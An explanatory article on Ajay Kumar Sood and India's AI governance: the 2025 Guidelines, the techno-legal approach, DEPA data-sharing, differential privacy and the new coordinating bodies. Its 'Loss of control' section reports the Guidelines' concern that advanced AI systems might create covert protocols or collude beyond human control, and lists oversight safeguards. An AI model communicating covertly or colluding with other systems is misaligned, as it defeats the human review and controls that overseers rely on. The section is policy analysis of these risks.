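# Ajay Kumar Sood and India's approach to AI governance

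## Sood's office and the making of India's AI governance guidelines

Ajay Kumar Sood is an Indian physicist who has served since April 2022 as Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) to the Government of India, advising the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology. His main contribution to AI policy came through the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a non-binding framework for companies and regulators that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for AI policy, released in November 2025. Sood chaired the advisory group that started the work in 2023, wrote a preface to the finished text and unveiled it. The Guidelines contain seven principles, leave enforcement to existing regulators such as the central bank, and advise against a separate AI law for now. Sood's office has since argued for a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build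 legal requirements into AI systems.

From 1973 to 1988, Sood worked at the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research in Kalpakkam, and during that time he earned a doctorate at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, according to IISc's *Prof Ajay K Sood appointed as Principal Scientific Adviser*. He then joined IISc's physics department, where he worked on quantum materials and soft condensed matter. NDTV reported that the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet approved him for a three-year term as Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), succeeding the biologist K. VijayRaghavan. That term ended in April 2025, but Sood is still in the post. He spoke as PSA on 27 October 2026, according to IANS's *PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth* (2026), and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *About Office of PSA* still listed him as the serving adviser in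 early December 2026, with no end date.

### What the adviser can and cannot do

The government created the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) in November 1999, with A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a missile engineer who later became president, as the first adviser. In 2018 it moved the office under the Cabinet Secretariat. The office's *Compendium of Manuals*, a disclosure under India's right-to-information law, lists duties such as coordinating science missions across ministries, preparing for emerging technologies and linking public and private research. It records no permits or authorisations granted. The office runs no subsidy programme, and its staff list has 29 names, including support staff.

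The PSA cannot license an AI model, fine a company or make rules, so if Sood's office wants a binding rule on AI, a ministry or regulator has to make it. The post's influence comes from access and the power to convene. Sood chairs the Prime Minister's Science, Technology and Innovation Advisory Council, according to the government portal India Science and Technology. That council has approved national missions, including one on AI, and oversees how departments carry them out.

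### From advisory group to published text

In 2023 the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI, chaired by the PSA. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business forum, dates the group to 9 November 2023 and describes its task as an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The drafting subcommittee included Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras; Debjani Ghosh, by 2025 a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT.

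Accounts differ on who created the subcommittee. According to the annexure to the Guidelines, the PSA's group did so "after extensive deliberations". Hindustan Times (2025) and a legal note on Mondaq credit MeitY and give the date as 9 November 2023, the same date USISPF gives for the parent group's formation. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since a group could hardly deliberate at length and appoint a subcommittee on the day it was formed. The difference affects how much of the final text can be traced to Sood. By the annexure's account, his group chose the first drafters, including Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma, who went on to write the final version.

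MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025 (some accounts say 7 January). It called for a "whole-of-government" approach and, as Storyboard18 reported, a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee. MeitY and the PSA's office could lead that effort, according to Hindustan Times. Comments were due by 27 January, but the consultation ran until 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the website of the government's AI programme. The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, trade associations, companies and individuals.

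In July 2025 MeitY formed a new drafting committee, chaired by Ravindran, to work through them. Its eleven members included officials from MeitY, the telecoms department and the IndiaAI Mission, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan and the policy researcher Amlan Mohanty. Sood was not a member. Judging by the affiliations in the annexure, no member came from a civil-liberties or consumer organisation.

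Sood formally launched the guidelines on 5 November 2025 alongside S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior official (Press Information Bureau, 2025). He told the audience that the framework's guiding principle was "Do No Harm" (News On AIR, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). He also spoke of sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test new products with some relief from legal liability.

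A newspaper report carried by LexisNexis (2025) called the final guidelines a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft and described their stance as "hands-off". The draft's principles drew largely on the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to a separate legal commentary on Mondaq. The final principles come from a committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), that reported only in August 2025. The proposed coordination committee became an AI Governance Group, chaired by the PSA. The final text kept the whole-of-government approach and the method of looking first for gaps in existing law.

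### The seven sutras

Ravindran's committee calls its principles *sutras*: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. Most would look familiar in any national AI strategy. People First, for instance, means that humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible, and Understandable by Design means that the systems should come with explanations that users and regulators can follow, as far as is technically feasible.

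Innovation over Restraint is less standard. Its key sentence in the Guidelines is "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Read strictly, this sutra is a tie-breaker. Suppose a regulator has to choose between letting banks use a new lending model now, with reporting duties, and holding it back for another year of tests. If the expected harm to borrowers is the same either way, the sutra favours letting the banks go ahead. If early use would hurt more borrowers, other things are not equal, and the regulator has to rely on fairness or safety instead. With a new technology, though, nobody may know which option would do more harm. The committee does not rank the sutras or settle who has to show that a harm is large enough to break the tie. In practice, outcomes would probably depend more often on who bears that burden of proof than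 on the principle itself.

Other passages favour innovation more strongly than the tie-breaker does. The committee advises regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" and to threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary". The Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), omits the tie-breaker's condition from its key takeaways, where the framework simply "prioritises innovation over restraint".

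### Existing regulators and existing law

The committee wants India to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Sector regulators would oversee these uses, such as the RBI and the finance ministry in banking and the Indian Council of Medical Research in biomedical research. A credit-scoring tool in a bank and a diagnostic tool in a hospital would fall under different authorities even if both ran on the same model. The model's developer would have no single regulator, and the committee acknowledges that India lacks a lead regulator for emerging technologies. Among the countries the Guidelines survey, the United Kingdom is the closest match, with existing regulators applying a shared set of principles. The European Union has instead passed an AI Act with duties that depend on the level of risk.

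Following the same reasoning, the committee says India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks". Its action plan lists amendments to existing laws for the medium term and new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" for the long term, but gives no dates for either.

The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content, as long as they do not initiate the transmission, select the recipient or modify the data. Because a chatbot composes its answers, the committee thinks this protection probably does not cover many generative systems. It asks for an amendment to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for what. On copyright, it notes that India's "fair dealing"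 exceptions may not cover much commercial AI training. It favours an exception for text and data mining, with protections for rights holders, but leaves the details to a separate government committee that has been studying the question since April 2025.

The committee favours graded liability when an AI system causes harm. A company's responsibility would depend on the function it performs, the level of risk it could anticipate and the care it took. The committee gives no scale or formula, so for now this is a direction for future rules. The RBI's committee had suggested tolerance towards first-time or one-off errors in finance. Ravindran's committee noted this, left enforcement strategy to each regulator, and added that the rule of law is paramount.

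For much of the rest, the committee relies on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. It proposes to reward companies that adopt them with access to sandboxes, public certification and technical help. As the industry matures, regulators may turn some of these measures into mandatory minimum requirements. The committee does not say how to judge maturity, so a company deciding whether to invest in a voluntary standard has little basis for predicting whether or when it will become mandatory.

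The committee sorts the risks into six categories:

| Category | Examples in the Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, adversarial inputs to critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | A decision about a job that rests on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Use of personal data to develop an AI system without consent |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability, regulatory change |
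| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons |

It also recommends special protection for children, because recommendation engines can favor engagement over their well-being, and for women, who are the main targets of abusive deepfakes. The committee doesn't rank the six categories, leaving that to a future Indian risk framework that it wants to be based on evidence of actual harm. To collect this evidence, it proposes a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report their own failures without fear of penalties.

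### Deepfakes and foetal scans

One of the committee's examples of this approach is a deepfake video in which a fraudster poses as someone's relative and asks for money. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act already punishes cheating by impersonation with a computer, and the criminal code of 2023, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, covers impersonation, forgery and defamation. These offences concern the deceit, so they apply whether or not the fraudster used AI. Online platforms also have duties to take down unlawful content.

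Harmful deepfakes are the Guidelines' clearest example of a problem that existing law adequately covers, but a law against them does not help anyone find the person responsible. The committee still calls them "a growing menace" and wants immediate action. It recommends an expert committee on standards for content authentication, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated material, but concedes that malicious actors can get around such tools.

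The other example is a possible gap in the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which is meant to prevent sex selection in India. The committee warns that AI models which analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and asks for a review of the Act. It does not say where the Act might fall short. One plausible difficulty is that a general image-analysis model has many legitimate medical uses and its developer may be far from any clinic. A user could take a scan made for an ordinary medical reason and run it through the software at home. A review would have to answer questions such as whether the Act covers the developer, the user or neither. If there is a gap, the committee's remedy is a targeted amendment to the Act.

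### Loss of control

The committee also briefly addresses loss of control, on the premise that AI systems can evolve in ways that are difficult to predict. Its main safeguard is human review at critical decision points, so that a person can check or override an output before it causes harm. Where a system acts too fast for a person to supervise, as in high-speed algorithmic trading, the committee suggests circuit breakers that halt activity automatically, along with automated checks and limits on what the system can do. For critical sectors, it adds regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols. Elsewhere in the document, it raises the possibility that advanced AI systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control".

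The passage ends with a recommendation to "require" human oversight and other safeguards, especially around critical infrastructure. That is stronger than the "encourage" and "guide" of nearby recommendations, but the document is non-binding, and the committee names no regulator or law that would impose the requirement. Most of the safeguards are suited to systems already in use, and the passage sets no capability threshold for extra tests and no conditions under which a developer should pause training. The preference for evidence of actual harm also fits poorly here, because the first solid evidence of a serious loss of control might be the event itself.

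Sood's preface names deepfakes, misinformation, algorithmic bias and threats to national security as risks, but does not mention loss of control. The omission is limited evidence of his views, since the preface is only one page long and he put his name to a document that covers the subject. Still, his selection is consistent with the guidelines, which cover deepfakes and discrimination much more fully than systems that escape human control. On method, Sood describes a techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures, whereas the committee's summary puts voluntary measures first, with techno-legal tools to support them "as appropriate".

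### Is existing law enough?

The main published objection came from the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital-rights group, during the consultation on the January draft. IFF (2025) argued that general ethical principles and self-regulation by companies are a useful start but "simply not enough" to protect people's rights. It wanted enforceable legal standards, and it listed mass data scraping, automated profiling and biased algorithms in gig work among the problems specific to AI. The objection still applies to the November version, which also relies on broad principles and voluntary compliance.

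In response to the draft, the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, argued instead that "AI" is really advanced machine learning, that such applications have existed for 30 years, and that many concerns attributed to AI are not specific to it. If that is right, general laws on fraud, privacy and discrimination are the natural place to start. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, called the draft a welcome step and hoped for further rounds of public comment.

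Ravindran's committee defends its choice by arguing that existing laws already cover many AI harms, that heavy compliance duties could hold back a young industry, and that regulators have limited capacity. It also argues that voluntary codes are quicker to change and that experience with them can provide evidence for binding rules later. It accepts that existing laws work only if regulators enforce them predictably and on time.

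This last condition is demanding. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, an annexure to the Guidelines lists four statutes, including laws that protect disabled people, transgender people and members of disadvantaged castes and tribes. To use any of them, a rejected applicant would have to find out that software had made the decision and show that it had treated a protected group differently. The committee recommends transparency reports and complaint channels that might help, but the reports would be voluntary. Data protection was another weak point. The committee cites the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 as the law that governs the use of personal data without consent to train AI, but the Act was not yet in force when the committee wrote, because the government had not finalised the rules under it.

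Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, said that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems, ANI reported. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines' legal status, because any existing restrictions come from other laws. The committee suggests only that high-risk applications in areas such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards".

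The law on deepfakes has changed since the launch. In November 2025, according to LexisNexis, the government was consulting separately on a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would require labels on AI-generated content on social media. By February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed the IT Amendment Rules 2026, with faster takedown deadlines for harmful AI-generated content, among India's existing safeguards. The committee had recommended this kind of targeted change to existing rules instead of a new AI law. The change also gives IFF's side some support, because within about three months the government had added binding rules on deepfakes, the committee's own example of a problem that existing law could handle. The Bureau's list of legal foundations for responsible AI includes no change to the law on sex selection.

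## How the techno-legal approach is meant to work

Much of MeitY's Guidelines depends on regulators whose capacity the drafting committee considers limited. The techno-legal approach is meant to ease that problem by moving part of the work into software. The Guidelines define it as using technology "to embed legal requirements directly into system design".

A rule might let a lender keep a customer's bank statement for only 30 days. Ordinarily, the lender promises to delete the file, and a regulator may or may not inspect its servers later. In a techno-legal system, the file could stay encrypted inside a controlled environment, with a key that expires on day 30. A weaker version would only record each time someone opened the file, which would help an auditor find and prove a violation afterwards but would not prevent it. The committee's description covers both versions.

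Sood's office made a fuller case in a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, released on 23 January 2026. According to Independent Directors Databank (2026), the office argues that traditional "command-and-control" laws cannot deal with AI systems alone because these systems adapt, spread quickly and cross borders. The framework combines baseline legal safeguards, sector rules, technical controls and institutions, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. The office does not want it to replace traditional laws.

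In his preface to the Guidelines, Sood links the approach to digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared systems such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and UPI payments. The approach is appealing because engineers can build a safeguard into a shared system once and have it apply to every user. The committee adds that such measures should serve a clear regulatory objective and tend to work best when they have already been tested.

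### Controls from collection to use

The white paper applies controls at five stages of an AI system's life, starting with data collection and data protection, according to the law firm AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*. The tools include privacy-enhancing technologies and "AI firewalls", according to the Data Security Council of India's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026). An AI firewall sits between a model and its users and can block harmful requests or answers. *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026), a summary by the civil-service coaching company Vision IAS, also lists synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model.

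These tools and the ones in the Guidelines address the following risks, listed roughly in the order of a system's life cycle. The last column gives the duties that fit most closely.

| Point in the system's life | Risk | Technical control | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Use of personal data without permission | Consent tokens, synthetic data | Consent |
| Sharing data | Leaks or unauthorised copying | Encryption, isolated computing environments | Confidentiality, purpose limits |
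| Training | A model that memorises records or learns a bias | Differential privacy, checks on the dataset | Privacy, non-discrimination |
| Use | Harmful answers, deepfakes | AI firewalls, watermarks | Removal of unlawful content, labelling |
| After a complaint | Data that someone wants erased, unclear responsibility | Machine unlearning, audit logs | Erasure, accountability |

Machine unlearning is the least convincing of these. A hospital can delete a patient's file, but the file has already influenced the internal numbers of any model trained on it. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which can be very expensive. iSPIRT, a think tank, is among the strongest supporters of the techno-legal approach, yet a post in its *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* calls unlearning without such retraining an unsolved problem. *Bridge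 the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) compares the technique with the requirements of the EU's AI Act and identifies critical gaps in many of the proposed uses. Different organisations may also develop, distribute and deploy a model, so someone who asks one of them to erase data may not reach the others. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examines this difficulty under EU privacy law.

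Vision IAS reports that the difficulties acknowledged in the white paper also include the trade-off between privacy and performance and the need to distinguish AI users from AI subjects. In a hospital, the doctor is the user of a diagnostic model, while the patient is the subject and bears the consequences of a mistake. A control that requires only the doctor to accept the terms would not cover the patient, who most needs protection.

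### DEPA and its designers

The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data by permission. iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, and NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on it in 2020. The first working version, the Account Aggregator system, followed in 2021. A person who wants a loan can use it to send bank records to a lender. The person's consent is a digital token that states which data the lender may receive, for what purpose and for how long.

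The token controls the transfer but not what the lender does next. The lender might use the records to sell other products, or keep them too long, and neither the customer nor the bank would have a technical way to detect this. iSPIRT has since designed two extensions to address this kind of problem. One lets a company run a finished model on someone's data without seeing the data, and the other, DEPA for AI Training, covers training new models.

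iSPIRT was also close to the people who recommended its design. Its co-founder Sharad Sharma helped to write both the January 2025 draft and the final Guidelines. Even the wording overlaps. The committee's slogan for the approach is "digital architecture enforces what law requires", and iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* has the same phrase without "digital".

This does not show that Sharma steered the committee improperly or had money at stake. iSPIRT relies on volunteers and publishes its DEPA code openly. The committee also attached real caveats to DEPA, which a captured committee might have left out. Still, an organisation's belief in its own design is a kind of conflict of interest, and the Guidelines would be more persuasive about DEPA for AI Training if the committee had compared it with a rival system.

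### A hospital's patient records

On 30 October 2026, S. Krishnan of MeitY unveiled a draft handbook for DEPA for AI Training at a roundtable in Bengaluru, where Sood and Sharma were among the speakers. MeitY prepared it with iSPIRT, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The handbook describes a "Data Deadlock", in which hospitals, banks and public agencies hold useful data that they cannot safely share. According to the handbook, removing names and ID numbers is not enough, because others may still be able to re-identify people and the data becomes less useful.

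Suppose a hospital wants to let a start-up train a model that finds brain tumours in MRI scans, a task for which iSPIRT has built a demonstration. By iSPIRT's account, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital de-identifies the scans and describes the dataset in a catalogue.
2. The hospital and the start-up sign an electronic contract that software can read. It sets out which scans the start-up may use, for what purpose and with what privacy safeguards.
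3. The hospital encrypts the scans and loads them into a "confidential clean room", an isolated environment that relies on security features in the processor. The hardware issues a cryptographic proof of which code is running, and the system decrypts the scans only after checking that the conditions hold.
4. The start-up's code trains the model inside the clean room, perhaps on scans from several hospitals at once.
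5. The trained model and the logs leave the clean room. The scans do not, and the start-up never sees them.

The records cover the dataset's description, the contract signatures, the hardware's proof and the amount of privacy protection used up. An auditor could use them to check that the agreed code ran on the agreed data within the agreed privacy limit, but not whether a radiologist had labelled the tumours correctly or whether the model would work on patients in another state.

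In this example, the hospital gives permission through the contract, and no patient issues a consent token. DEPA for AI Training uses bulk de-identified data, as Business Standard explains, and individual consent belongs to the separate Account Aggregator system. Readers can easily miss this because the Guidelines introduce DEPA as a system of consent tokens and Vision IAS describes the white paper's plans for it as "consent-driven data sharing".

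Whether patients also have to consent is a legal question that the software cannot settle. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 generally requires consent for processing personal data, and its definition of processing appears to include AI training when people are identifiable, according to NDTV's opinion article *India's AI Summit 2026*. The article adds that neither the Act nor its draft rules explain how consent applies to training. A hospital could not rely on removing names to argue that its scans are no longer personal data, because simple anonymisation leaves a risk of re-identification, according to the handbook.

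Critics of the handbook raised the consent problem soon after its release, and iSPIRT published a reply. The best evidence in the reply comes from Canada, where in 2004 a stroke registry asked hospitals to get opt-in consent from every patient. Participation fell sharply, and in-hospital mortality was 6.9% among patients who consented, compared with 21.7% among the others. Training data drawn only from the consenting patients would have included too few of the most serious cases.

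This is a good argument against asking every patient to opt in, but it does not show that patients should have no say. Hospitals could notify patients and let them opt out, or ask an ethics board to approve each project. iSPIRT accepts that consent is still needed where the law requires it, and it proposes "data collaboratives" that could bargain for a share of the value on behalf of groups of people. But it expects most of these collaboratives to be for-profit companies, which might not put patients ahead of the hospitals and developers who pay them.

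Other critics said the design was not new, and pointed to Finland's Findata, secure data environments in Britain's National Health Service and a brain-tumour project led by Penn Medicine. iSPIRT answers that its contribution is a common protocol. It says the 71 institutions in the Penn Medicine project had to spend years negotiating separate agreements and custom connections, and that standard contracts could shorten this process. That seems plausible, though the time saved depends on many hospitals adopting the same protocol.

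### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is one of the handbook's four technical pillars. It is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the training process. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible trained models,

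P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

If ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular patient's scan was in the training data can then raise that estimate to at most 2.72 / (1 + 2.72), or about 73%, however closely they study the finished model. With ε = 0.1 the ceiling is about 52%, so the attacker learns almost nothing. With ε = 8 it is above 99.9%, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection in the worst case, although real attacks may do less well.

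The losses also add up. If the hospital lets a second start-up train on the same scans with ε = 1, the combined ε is 2 and the ceiling rises to about 88%. A "privacy budget" is a limit on this total that the hospital agrees not to exceed. The unit of protection also matters. If the guarantee covers each scan rather than each patient, someone with three scans has an effective ε of 3, and the ceiling is about 95%. A promise of differential privacy in a contract therefore means very little unless the contract states both ε and the unit of protection.

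iSPIRT's software supports Opacus, a programming library that limits each record's influence on each training step and then adds random noise. (Methods of this kind usually give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small extra allowance for failure.) More noise protects patients better but makes the model less accurate, and rare conditions are likely to suffer most because the model has few examples to learn from. The committee concedes that privacy tools can reduce performance on some benchmarks. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies* likewise warns that they are "not silver bullets". In a tumour detector, the cost of privacy could be missed tumours, so someone with clinical expertise has to decide how much is acceptable.

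### Pilots, and what happens after training

DEPA for AI Training has not yet faced that choice in a working hospital. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots in finance and healthcare were still being planned on 31 October 2026. According to the handbook, the framework could help unlock $500 billion in AI-driven value for India's economy by 2030, but without pilots there is little evidence for this projection. It is too early to rely on the scheme by the committee's own standard, which is that techno-legal measures work best when previously tested.

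The related system for running finished models is further along. It was first used in production to check whether a financial-technology company's customers already had accounts at a bank. The company sent encrypted customer details to a clean room that held the bank's records, and the software returned only yes or no. iSPIRT reports more than two million queries in the first two weeks, 99% of which took less than a tenth of a second. This is good evidence that clean rooms can be fast enough for banks, but weak evidence about how well they work for training, where the computation is much heavier and the finished model may itself reveal something about the data.

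The committee also concedes that DEPA has a limited role once a model is trained. The start-up in the hospital example could follow every term on data use and still sell its model to a clinic with different scanners, where the model performs badly. For such problems, the committee wants audits for bias, transparency about how systems reach decisions, and specific rules for high-risk sectors.

### Duties that software can and cannot enforce

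Rahul Matthan, who later helped write the final Guidelines, questioned the approach in a January 2025 article. According to iSPIRT, he doubted that techno-legal tools were practical for AI, and in particular that they could establish who is liable for a harm. iSPIRT replied that software can automate any policy whose rules are unambiguous and computable, as long as someone documents the exceptions.

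This test is reasonable, but many legal duties meet it only in part. Software can check that a consent token exists, has not expired and covers the stated purpose, but not whether the patient understood the request or felt free to refuse. To enforce a retention limit, it can delete a file on a fixed date, but developers may already have trained a model on it by then.

Limits on data use are even harder to enforce. iSPIRT concedes that current technology may not be able to enforce these limits or data minimisation (the duty to use no more data than necessary) in advance, so it proposes tests to detect violations afterwards. For these duties, the approach gives regulators better evidence, but they still have to do the checking it was supposed to spare them.

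Fairness needs more judgement. iSPIRT suggests that a clean room could calculate the demographic make-up of a dataset and compare it with a baseline from regulators. That would catch a tumour dataset with hardly any women in it. But a model trained on equal numbers of men and women could still miss more tumours in women, so regulators would also have to test its results and decide which errors matter most and how large a gap to tolerate. Proportionality is even harder to put into code, because someone has to weigh a benefit against an intrusion, for example to judge whether a hospital should use facial recognition to catch a few thieves.

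On Matthan's point about liability, iSPIRT proposes an "AI Chain" that would record which model ran, when and under whose responsibility, without storing the content. This record would help a court establish what happened, but the court would still have to decide whether the developer or the hospital had been careless.

iSPIRT's broader argument is that India has too few judges and auditors to govern AI for 1.4 billion people by hand. This is persuasive for routine, high-volume duties such as checking consent tokens. iSPIRT goes too far when it calls techno-legal regulation the only practicable way to regulate AI effectively, since the hardest cases would still go to the same overstretched judges and auditors.

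### Labels and watermarks

The duty to label AI-generated content seems easy to automate, because a company can program its image generator to mark every picture. The committee discusses watermarks and other unique identifiers, including the industry standard C2PA, which attaches a record of origin to a file. It also discusses tools that could trace harmful content to a particular model.

These tools work best on people who are not trying to evade them. A fraudster might strip out the record, damage the watermark by editing the video, or choose a generator that never adds one. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether a video is real, and viewers who learn to trust unmarked videos may become easier to deceive. The committee also acknowledges that tracing content poses risks to citizens' privacy. For example, a system that traces fraudulent deepfakes could also be used to identify people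 who make political satire.

The Guidelines propose an expert committee whose standards would focus on "certifying information as genuine", which could avoid part of the evasion problem. A bank or news agency could sign its own videos, and viewers could check the signature. A fraudster would then have to forge the signature instead of just removing a label. This would suit large institutions, but most genuine videos come from ordinary people, who are unlikely to sign anything. It also would not help with a call from someone impersonating a relative.

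### Foreign and open-weight models

Next IAS, another coaching company, says the framework keeps AI systems in line with Indian law whether they are "developed domestically or sourced globally". This is ambitious, because DEPA can set conditions for a foreign company that wants Indian hospital data but not for one that trains abroad on data from the open internet. If that company offers its model in India, regulators can still regulate how it is used. The RBI, for example, could require banks to put an AI firewall around any model they use, wherever it came from.

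The techno-legal approach is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The RBI still supervises a bank that downloads one, but a fraudster who runs the same model on a private computer can leave out the firewall and the watermark, and Indian authorities might not know. The approach can therefore make regulated companies more reliable, but it offers much less protection against people already willing to break the law.

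Even for companies within reach, a technical standard needs legal force. Under draft rules from 2026, online intermediaries would have to follow MeitY's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk losing their protection from liability for users' content (AZB & Partners, *India AI Regulatory Tracker*, 2026). MeitY could use this power to impose a labelling standard on social media platforms. The power would have less effect on developers of generative models, because the committee doubts that many of their systems have this protection.

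MeitY is also considering legislation on AI, although its form and scope were still open when the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the plans in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety and deepfakes among its main subjects (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

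## The coordinating group and the AI Safety Institute, as planned and as created

MeitY's Guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG) to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise that group. The IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had already announced, would provide technical support. In April 2026, about five months after the Guidelines were published, MeitY set up the TPEC. It also created an AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in place of the AIGG, with a different chair and a wider remit.

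### The PSA loses the chair

Ravindran's committee wanted the AIGG to be a small, permanent body under the PSA. MeitY instead made the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chair of the AIGEG, with the minister of state as vice-chair and Sood as an ordinary member. MeitY set up the group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The membership list below comes from MeitY's notification, as reproduced on the government portal Vikaspedia.

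| | AIGG, as proposed | AIGEG, as created |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science and technology, telecoms |
| Regulators and similar bodies | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities, medical research, universities | None |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the PSA | NITI Aayog, PSA, Chief Economic Adviser |
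| Security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |

The committee had called its list illustrative, so MeitY was free to change it. Still, dropping every regulator is a large change in a system that leaves enforcement to regulators. The finance ministry is represented through its Department of Economic Affairs, but the RBI, which would have to enforce any rule on banks' use of AI, has no seat. Size may be part of the reason, since the institutions named in the proposal would have filled at least 15 seats and the AIGEG has ten.

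MeitY's notification gives no reason for the change of chair, so any explanation is inference. A minister may have been chosen because a minister, unlike an adviser, can take a proposal to cabinet and answer for it in parliament. The group also gained a brief on jobs, which is politically sensitive and may have been another reason. Or MeitY may have wanted to keep control of a subject for which it is formally responsible.

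MeitY promotes the AI industry, and its minister now also leads the group that is supposed to ensure that AI companies are held to account. Sood would have been more independent of that promotional role, but as an adviser, he might have struggled to get the home ministry or the RBI to change course.

### Deploy, pilot or defer

Most of the AIGEG's terms of reference repeat the functions that Ravindran's committee proposed for the AIGG: coordinating policy, overseeing national initiatives, promoting responsible innovation, studying risks and legal gaps, and issuing guidelines on how companies comply with Indian law. The last three terms of reference are new. They follow the government's Economic Survey, which identified a need for an authority to align the use of AI with "labour realities" and social stability.

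Under these new terms, the group must draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, including which jobs AI will affect and where. It must also assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, taking account of India's many informal workers. Finally, it must sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the available data and skills, the state of the law and the labour market's ability to adjust.

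Evidence of safety is not a separate criterion. A tool that sets the order in which a doctor sees hospital patients might have plenty of data, trained users, a clear legal position and no effect on jobs, and still miss too many emergencies. The group could treat safety as part of readiness, but the terms do not require this. It is also unclear whom a "defer" label would bind. Without a law or a regulator's order behind it, it would probably stop only the government's own projects.

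### An expert committee with three industry seats

MeitY set up the TPEC on the same day as the AIGEG. Its order, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), names six members:

- S. Krishnan, as MeitY's secretary, in the chair
- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras
- Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar
- a representative of NASSCOM, the software industry's association
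- a representative of the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM set up
- a representative of MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers

The committee's duties closely follow the Guidelines. It briefs the coordinating group on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps, developments abroad and India's diplomacy on AI. (The order still calls that group the "AI Governance Group".)

Its membership is further from the plan. Ravindran's committee had asked for experts in law and public policy and in national security, including law enforcement, as well as engineers and officials. MeitY reserved no seat for law and public policy or for national security, while half the members represent industry. The industry members know what a rule would cost companies, which is useful, but no member is assigned to represent the people who use AI systems or are subject to them. Krishnan also convenes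 the AIGEG, so MeitY controls both that group and much of the advice it receives.

### What the new bodies have done

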